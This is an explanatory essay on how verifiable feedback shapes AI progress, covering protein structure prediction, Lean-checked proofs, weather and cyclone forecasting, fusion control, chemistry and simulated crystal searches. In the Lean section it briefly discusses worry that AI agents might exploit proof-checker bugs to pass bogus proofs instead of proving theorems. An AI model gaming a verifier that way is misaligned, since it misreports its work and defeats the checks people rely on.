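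Other researchers could reproduce the design once they knew about it. David Baker's team at the University of Washington soon released RoseTTAFold, and Burley and colleagues say its reported accuracy was comparable.

General AI models give a rough idea of what is possible without a specialised design. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested twelve coding agents on proteins from CASP's 2024 round and barred them from using specialised neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on proteins with a close template, but scored less than half as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with no template. These scores may overstate the agents' ability, because the structures had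 been public long enough for the models to have seen them in training.

*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested three general models on newer proteins, though only twelve of them. The models tried to name pairs of amino acids that touch despite being far apart along the chain. Without tools or a list of related proteins, they were right 19% to 37% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. But they may have learned from much the same data as AlphaFold. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that the latest Claude models can predict the next amino acid even in little-studied proteins. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that general models remember proteins instead of working out how they fold. So far, results from general models don't show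 that protein folding could have been solved without the archives.

Zheng's test also illustrates how hard it is to check a predicted structure without an experiment. The Rosetta software and a traditional model of the forces between atoms are two standard ways of scoring a structure, and both were barely better than chance at picking the better of an agent's two attempts. Because a predicted structure can't be checked against simple rules like a finished sudoku, the archive had to serve as the verifier during training. CASP then confirmed that the program had learned something general.

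### Proteins and RNA in CASP's 2024 round

CASP's sixteenth round, CASP16, works as a natural experiment on the importance of data. In 2024 it tested 110 research groups on several kinds of molecule. Most of the successful groups used some version of AlphaFold, so large differences between categories probably have more to do with the molecules and the available data than with the teams. Kryshtafovych and colleagues summarise the results:

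| Task | Result in CASP16 | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median best GDT_TS above 90 out of 100 | Little |
| Complexes of several proteins | Median best score for predicting contacts about 0.8 out of 1 | Structures, compared with single proteins |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor scores on 3 of 8 targets, even after one group's notable progress | Shared evolutionary history |
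| RNA | Almost all predictions poor when no related structure was known | Structures |

Predictions for single proteins had hardly improved since 2022, probably because they already matched the measurements about as closely as measurement error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants missed no target's overall fold. Most of the weak predictions were for large proteins. The best individual entrant was an automatic server, whereas for much of CASP's history people who adjusted predictions by hand had beaten the servers.

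Antibodies show that success depends on more than the number of known structures. Most proteins that work together have evolved together, so their sequences contain clues about how they fit. An antibody develops inside one animal in response to an invader, so the two have no shared evolutionary history to provide such clues. The group that best predicted how antibodies fit their targets combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method of fitting molecules together, and generated a very large number of candidates.

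RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called bases, many of which pair up. CASP16 included 42 RNA targets, and the best deep-learning methods (those using large neural networks) did no better on them than traditional ones. Predictions usually got the standard base pairs right and the unusual ones wrong. For one RNA, the closest prediction included none of the six unusual pairs in the measured structure.

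Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason RNA structure prediction lags behind protein structure prediction is a shortage of data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, whereas in 2020 it released about 14,000 structures of all kinds, most of them proteins. But RNA also differs from proteins in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the gap is due to data. The forces between RNA's units are different, which may make the problem inherently harder, and most RNA molecules probably have no single stable shape. Traditional methods, which depend less on training data, also failed when no related structure was known. This doesn't establish that RNA is inherently harder, because those methods had struggled with proteins too before AlphaFold.

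A newer program, RNAbpFlow from Virginia Tech, gives some evidence that design also matters. It takes an RNA's base pairs as input and needs no data on evolutionary relatives. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that it predicted 12 of 14 RNA structures correctly in a blind test, while AlphaFold 3 predicted 8. Better use of existing knowledge about RNA can apparently make up for some of the missing data. However, fourteen structures is a small sample, and programs that use evolutionary data still have an advantage on larger and more complex RNAs.

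### CASP17

CASP's organisers chose the categories for the 2026 round, CASP17, to encourage breakthroughs where "deep learning has yet to deliver". These include antibodies and other immune complexes, small molecules bound to proteins, RNA and DNA, and molecules that switch between several shapes. The round also covers proteins that remain difficult, such as very large ones and those with few known relatives.

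The organisers presented the results in Rome at the end of November 2026. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes. The team's system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs and selects the best result. The rankings alone can't settle whether anyone has solved the antibody problem, because a team can come first without its predictions being close to the measured structures.

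The blind test, CASP, has been short of secure funding. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), the news site STAT reported that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year.

### What predicted structures have made faster

AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of a protein of 256 amino acids in under a minute on one graphics chip, once a search has found related proteins. By late 2022, DeepMind's public database contained about 200 million predictions. Predictions speed up experiments because researchers can use them to interpret unclear X-ray or microscope data. In CASP16, predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

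Designing a drug requires more than a protein's shape. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, so chemists also need to know where a molecule attaches and how strongly. AlphaFold 3 can predict where it attaches, and in CASP16 its median error was just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want an error below 1 ångström, which only about half of the predictions achieved. These were also fairly easy cases, since drug companies had already studied the proteins and the Protein Data Bank contained similar molecules. Performance falls sharply for new combinations of protein and molecule.

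Predictions of binding strength were much worse. The best rank correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. If there are no ties, this means putting two molecules in the right order about 71% of the time. The organisers then gave the entrants the measured structures and let them try again, but their predictions did not improve, so even a perfect structure would not have been enough for these methods to predict binding strength accurately.

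Many proteins also change shape as they work, and AlphaFold 2 tends to predict whichever shape is most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes, and entrants accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one of them. Researchers also can't learn much from a protein's structure about whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Drug developers still have to test that in cells, animals and people, and AlphaFold has not made those tests any faster.

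## What happens where a computer can check the answer?

A computer can check a mathematical proof without the kind of experiment needed to confirm a predicted protein structure. Feedback for AI is therefore easier to get in mathematics, algorithms and software than in any other field, and in 2026 AI settled questions in these areas that experts had worked on for decades. But the computer confirms only that a proof is valid, so people still have to make sure that it proves what they meant and work out why the result is true.

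### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Lean, the language used for the Riemann hypothesis proof, is the most popular proof-checking system among mathematicians. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

An even number is twice some whole number. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even, a person has to supply the whole number that gives the sum when doubled, which is m + n. Lean then checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). If the person supplies m + n + 1 instead, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

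A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid, so readers have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a public library of nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Like the Protein Data Bank, Mathlib was available to AI companies for free.

Writing formal proofs used to be very slow because Lean needs every step, even those a human author would skip as obvious. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI now does most of the translation from human-written proofs to formal ones.

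The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bug that made Lean 4.33.1 mark a bogus proof as checked. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people began to worry that AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of writing real proofs. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker that has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

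### How AI learns and searches with a check

A developer can use the result of Lean's proof check as the score in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way in 2024. The system tried to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, and each proof that Lean accepted made the system more likely to write similar ones.

Lean only passes or fails a proof, so it doesn't give the graded score that Wei recommends. AI systems work around this limit by splitting a hard theorem into smaller ones that Lean can accept separately. They can also check a proof's steps as they write it. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes steps and Lean checks each one. The agent solved nine open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős.

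Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a model that writes such proofs with another that looks for flaws and sends the proofs back for revision. In February 2026, mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems they had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result. Aletheia's verifier is also a language model, so it can miss errors that Lean would catch.

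AlphaEvolve's cycle of rewriting and scoring programs also suits everyday problems. Suppose a delivery company wants shorter routes for its vans:

1. Someone writes a simple program that plans routes, and a second program that adds up the kilometres.
2. A language model reads the best route planners so far and writes altered versions.
3. The computer runs every version and measures its routes.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the planners with the shortest routes, and the cycle starts again from them.

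It doesn't matter if most of the changes are useless, because the scoring program easily discards them. The result is a program that people can reuse for new deliveries. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips and improve the analysis of genomic data.

Checks on ordinary software are usually weaker than those in mathematics. Programmers run tests, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to include. Proof offers more certainty for narrow questions. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Amazon runs automatic solvers a billion times a day to check the security settings on its cloud storage. Those solvers are reliable because they handle only questions in a simple logical language.

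### Old proofs, newly checked

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it.

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of Wiles's proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says people's mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about which parts to do first. The agents also needed software from Peng's group at Columbia University. In early attempts they lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to the group's platform, Prove2Me, which keeps a map of the theorems still to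 prove.

Nobody had seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the check mostly added certainty. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to produce a Lean proof himself. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do.

The check was more informative for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. People did more here than in the Fermat project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit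 31 contributors and show the blueprint that the agents received at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books.

Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's proof takes a different route. Specialists had relied on the flawed proof for decades, which suggests that expert review is a less dependable source of ground truth than it looks, even in mathematics.

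### New results

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

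OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as, roughly,

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million switches.

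Anthropic independently reached the same conclusion. Its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs for human readers.

People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried the problem in August 2026 and failed, though it improved a related result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Levent Alpöge's account of the successful attempt in November. By his account, he steered the search from a simpler setting to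 one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The check let mathematicians accept this proof within a day even though nobody had read it. Lean 4.33.1, which compiled the proof, had the bug that Trail of Bits found, so the independent checkers mattered. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of them accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Experts had needed months to check Wiles's 129-page proof.

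As with the 67 problems given to AlphaEvolve, an easy check didn't guarantee a solution. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) thought they might contain more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades, but noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

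Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but covers all natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

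For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's proof matched it. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is less secure. It depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

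A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't state its main theorem, which some readers overlook. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they expect a careless one to do lasting damage.

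A correct proof may also have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. The refutation still matters to theorists because they can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

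Understanding has fallen furthest behind. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Even a person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student he spent many hours verifying a difficult argument line by line, but had no intuition for it when his adviser asked.

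Counting a candidate's theorems made some sense when proving a theorem usually required understanding it. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) endorses a statement on hiring from a group of theory faculty. The statement advises committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them.

### Narrow systems or general models?

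AlphaProof was built for formal mathematics, but general models produced several of the most important results of 2026. Anthropic says the model behind the Fermat proof is general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, another general model, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

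General models have an advantage in this work because turning a published proof into Lean requires reading papers, filling in what they leave out, writing code and keeping track of a large project. A system that could only write Lean could do the last stage of each proof but couldn't read the paper. The specialized parts are now the tools around the model, such as the proof checker and the map of theorems.

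### Does the skill carry over to problems without a check?

If practice on checkable problems makes a model better at everything, then a field without good checks could still benefit from progress in mathematics. The results in mathematics offer only indirect evidence that such practice has this effect. A clean test would be to give one of two copies of a model extra practice on checkable problems, then have experts compare the two copies' work on questions that no program can score.

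Computers can't reliably check how well a proof is explained, and AI is much worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's nearly 100-page paper with Claude, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, was very poorly written. Fortnow thinks Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but better at writing them up, which suggests that the two skills can improve separately.

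In a more hopeful case from biology, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two himself, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an agent that runs on a general language model, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

Five drugs are too few to show that the AI chose better. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance. Even if the AI did choose better, the reason might be its broad training on biology texts rather than its training on mathematics or code. Peltz also had to test the drugs on cells to find out which ones worked.

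## When can a simulator or an archive replace experiments?

Peltz needed a laboratory, but researchers in weather forecasting, fusion, chemistry and materials science can often use old measurements or a calculation instead of a new experiment. How far they can trust the answer varies widely between these fields.

### Weather

Weather forecasts can be checked every day with almost no extra work, because weather services already measure temperature, wind and rain.

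Developers also have decades of past weather data to train on. The main archive is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It combines old observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the whole atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements, so it is partly simulator output. It also contains errors. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared forecasts for 2020 with ERA5 and with a second ECMWF dataset, and found that the choice of dataset could reverse the models' ranking.

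Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that ECMWF trained its AI system, AIFS ENS, on 38 years of ERA5 and eight years of ECMWF's own more recent records. The model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, then uses that prediction to predict the state after it.

The first AI models of this kind scored well but produced forecasts that were too smooth, because developers had trained them to minimise the squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, so the afternoon will be either 20°C or 30°C. A forecast of 25°C is always 5 degrees out, which gives a squared error of 25. A forecast of 30°C is right half the time and 10 degrees out the other half, so its average squared error is 50. The model therefore learns to predict 25°C, even though that temperature won't occur.

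Newer models avoid this by making several different forecasts, called an ensemble, which developers score together. One common score is

score = (average distance from the forecasts to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between the forecasts)

where lower is better. AIFS ENS makes two forecasts at a time in training. If they are 20°C and 30°C, the score is 5 − 5 = 0 whichever way the storm goes. Two forecasts of 25°C score 5 − 0 = 5. A model that picks each forecast at random from the two possibilities will sometimes pick the same one twice, but it still averages 2.5, so a blurry forecast is no longer the best strategy.

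ECMWF began using its first AI model operationally in February 2025 and added the ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that for forecasts several days ahead, the AI models' errors were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the centre's physics-based system. The AI models also located tropical cyclones more accurately but tended to underestimate their strength.

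Google DeepMind's cyclone model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade. By early September 2026, its five-day forecasts of storm tracks were beating the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30%, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones. Expert forecasters make the official forecasts using several good models, so this AI is already domain-superhuman at forecasting storm tracks.

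Experts still have a role. In October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards Louisiana. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center's forecast, which blends several models, was better on the storm's strength.

An AI model trained on an archive may still be useful for forecasting weather more extreme than anything in it. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported that AI models underestimated both how often the weather would break records and by how much, but they mostly tested models trained on squared error, which mutes extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ensembles, using record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45%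 of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Physics-based forecasts with a simple statistical correction did as well as the AI on this measure but worse on most others.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles were better for record heat and cold, but that their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. They warn that judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme is misleading. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low on those days, because the evaluation leaves out similar days when the extreme didn't occur.

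Climate is a harder case because climate models have to project decades ahead, to conditions that no archive contains (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). Their forecasts also can't be tested daily, since the result of a forecast for 2060 won't be available until then.

### Fusion

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Engineers hope to generate electricity by fusing atomic nuclei in the plasma. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. Time on a real tokamak is scarce, and losing control of the plasma can damage the machine, so an AI can't learn from scratch there by trial and error.

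DeepMind and its Swiss partners instead trained a controller in the fast simulator that, as Griffin and colleagues said, made up for the shortage of data. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, describe three stages:

1. An engineer specifies the plasma's shape, position and electric current, and a formula turns these goals into a score.
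2. A program practises in the simulator and gradually learns which magnet settings earn high scores.
3. The team loads the trained controller onto the real machine, a Swiss tokamak called TCV, with no further training.

On TCV, the controller set the voltages of all 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In the basic test, the typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, within the 2 cm that the team considered reasonable. The controller also held two separate plasmas in the machine at once for a fifth of a second. Conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after a lot of engineering.

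The team allowed for the simulator's flaws by adding sensor noise and delays, and by varying properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between practice runs, so that the controller couldn't rely on exact values. When a run entered conditions that they knew the simulator represented badly, they penalised the controller or stopped the run, and it learned to avoid those conditions. A later test on an American tokamak supports this approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that a controller could still work in conditions outside the range that its developers had varied in simulation, but less precisely.

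On the real machine, TCV's controllers still tended to settle slightly away from their targets. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, reduced this problem by giving the controller its current and accumulated errors as inputs. With other changes to the training, they improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation, then confirmed the improvements on TCV. Training each controller still required running 1,000 copies of the simulator at once.

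Fusion control is a weaker example of AI surpassing experts than storm-track forecasting. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compared a learned controller with a standard one in simulation and found them about equally accurate, though the learned one drove the coils less hard. The learned controller then ran on the real machine. The main benefit of learned control so far is that engineers can try a new plasma shape by changing the goal instead of redesigning the controller.

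Simulators are harder to check for tokamaks that haven't been built yet. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a controller for a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, an international reactor under construction in France. The controller worked well in simulation, but Griffin and colleagues expect no plasma experiments at ITER before the mid-2030s. Until then, engineers can only check the simulator against smaller machines.

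### Quantum chemistry

Chemists have known the Schrödinger equation, which governs electrons in molecules, since 1926, but solving it exactly is feasible only for very small systems. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates, so a full description depends on thirty numbers at once. Recording that description on a coarse grid, with ten points per coordinate, would take 10^30 entries.

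Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by tracking only the density of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates no matter how many electrons there are, so the same coarse grid needs only 1,000 entries. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is enough, in principle, to determine a molecule's lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula for the part of that energy that covers how electrons avoid one another, so chemists use approximate formulas, which cause most of DFT's error. Many common ones spread electrons out too much, which makes some chemical reactions look easier than they are.

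Small errors in energy can cause large errors in the predicted speed of a reaction, because the speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the barrier changes the predicted speed about tenfold. Good DFT methods often make errors of around 1.4 kilocalories per mole.

DFT is also slow when a chemist needs millions of calculations, for example to follow how the atoms in a molecule move. Developers therefore train models called learned force fields, which use the positions of the atoms to predict the energy and the force on each atom, thousands of times faster than DFT. The largest training set for molecules is OMol25, released in 2025 by Meta and its partners, with more than 100 million DFT calculations. Stanford HAI notes that these cover 83 elements and structures of up to 350 atoms. The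 calculations took about six billion processor-hours, or roughly 60 processor-hours per calculation.

A model trained on OMol25 reproduces DFT's errors. Meta's team made these errors smaller by choosing one of the more accurate DFT formulas. But even a model that reproduced all 100 million results perfectly would be no more accurate than DFT, and testing it on more DFT results could not reveal the errors they share. To find those errors, chemists need laboratory measurements or more exact calculations, which are too slow for all but small molecules.

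### Predicted crystals

Materials scientists use density functional theory (DFT) to predict whether a new crystal would be stable. A crystal is stable if no combination of other materials made from the same atoms has lower energy. Iron rusts, for example, because iron oxide has lower energy than separate iron and oxygen.

In 2023 Google DeepMind used this test in a very large search for new crystals. Its system, GNoME, generated candidates and used a neural network to predict which were stable. DFT calculations then checked the most promising candidates, and the results became training data for the next round. The share of these candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% by the end.

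DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals that would be stable relative to previously known materials. About 380,000 remained after excluding those that would break down into other new crystals on the list. DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, or about one for every 500 on the final list. These syntheses are good evidence that some predictions are right, but weak evidence about the rest, because chemists don't choose what to make at random.

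The 80% success rate measures agreement with DFT calculations, which treat each crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. In many real materials, two similar metals can swap places at random, so an ordered crystal that looks new may be a known disordered one. The calculations also don't show whether a stable crystal can be made in practice. Even with robots to do the mixing and heating, someone has to find a synthesis route for each one.

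GNoME's search was very good at finding crystals with low energy according to DFT, the property it checked, but it had no check for most of what makes a material useful. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection of its crystals in 2024 and found little evidence that any were at once new, credible and useful. Some contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want. DeepMind had picked out several hundred possible lithium conductors, which might improve batteries, but a battery maker would also need to know whether such a material is cheap, safe and durable.

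### Do models learn the laws behind simulated data?

If a simulator can supply unlimited data, a model might learn the underlying law and then predict correctly in situations it has never seen. *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?*, an essay based on a talk by Keivan (2026), describes a small test of this in which three bodies, such as stars, move under one another's gravity. The law is simple, but the motion is often chaotic, so a model can't succeed just by memorising paths.

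Keivan trained five neural networks, each with about 37,000 adjustable numbers, on 20 million examples from 100,000 simulated ten-second runs. Two were general designs, including a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The other three had some physics built in, much as AlphaFold 2 had geometry built in. Training penalized one of these for predictions that broke the conservation of energy. Another calculated the motion from a learned formula for the total energy. The third, a graph network, explicitly represented the effect of each body on every other body.

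The graph network easily outperformed the small transformer, which predicted that single bodies would wiggle in empty space, as if it had learned the shapes of orbits without learning that orbits need a second body. Keivan then enlarged the transformer to a million parameters and trained it on more than 60 million examples. Over 30-second runs, the larger transformer beat the graph network, mainly because it was more accurate beyond the ten seconds that the training runs lasted.

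But neither network had learned the law of gravity. Even in runs similar to the training runs, a body would sometimes veer off with nothing pulling it. The failures were clearer in a system resembling the Sun, Earth and Moon. All three bodies started out moving in one plane, and gravity can't pull them out of it because it acts along the lines between them. The transformer predicted that the Earth and Moon would leave the plane immediately. The graph network kept them roughly in the plane but sent the Earth towards the Sun.

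One small experiment can show that plentiful, accurate data is not always enough, but not that larger models or different training would also fail. The larger transformer's improvement is some reason to think they might do better. The comparison between designs is also imperfect, because only the transformer was given the last eight positions. Keivan had also removed runs in which bodies passed very close together, so the networks had little chance to learn how gravity behaves at short distances.

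A model doesn't always need to learn the physical laws behind its data. DeepMind's cyclone model presumably hasn't learned the equations of the atmosphere, but it can still forecast because next week's weather usually resembles weather in the archive. Not knowing the laws matters more when people want to design something unlike anything in the data, as they often do.

### Molecular nanotechnology

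Molecular nanotechnology, or building machines molecule by molecule, would be very unlike anything in the data. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In some older alignment proposals, a limited AI would design such machines, and people would use them to scan a brain for emulation or to stop others from building dangerous AI.

The idea looks well suited to a simulator because the physics is known and DFT can calculate the individual steps. In 2008, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two advocates of the field, described nine molecular tools for building diamond. They used DFT to study hundreds of reaction steps, including ones that might go wrong.

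Whole machines are much larger. One well-known design for a molecular gear has about 3,500 atoms, ten times as many as the largest structures in OMol25. The time for a standard DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so the gear would take about 1,000 times as long as one of those structures. A learned force field could model the gear quickly, but the gear would be larger and more unusual than any structure in its training data.

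Small errors would also add up. Suppose a machine builds the gear one atom at a time, and each placement succeeds 99.9% of the time. The chance of getting all 3,500 placements right is 0.999^3500, or about 3%. If each placement succeeds only 99% of the time, the chance is practically zero. An energy error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole can be enough to cause this tenfold change in the failure rate. The machine could inspect its work and fix mistakes, but engineers would then have to design and test the inspection system too.

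Experiments have tested little of this. In 1989 researchers at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name, and in 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. These experiments show that people can position atoms, but they are far from producing a working gear. Molecular machines have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank and no regular blind test like CASP, so an AI could produce thousands of designs that work in simulation without anyone knowing how many would work in reality.

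Proteins offer a more testable route, because protein designers can make and test their designs in an ordinary laboratory, and they already have an archive. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineers could start with designed proteins, which cells can manufacture. But proteins are softer and less precise than the diamond machines he later described, so success with proteins would not show whether those machines would work.

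### How accurate does a simulator have to be?

Weather models can be very useful despite occasional large errors, because nobody chooses the weather, so a rare error does harm only as often as the weather happens to trigger it. When people use a simulator to design something, Goodhart's law applies, because optimising for a high score favours designs that the simulator mistakenly overrates.

A short calculation shows what is needed. Let T(x) be the true quality of a design x and S(x) its score in the simulator. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every design that the optimiser can reach. Let a be the design with the best score and b the design that is really best. Then

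T(a) ≥ S(a) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ T(b) − 2ε

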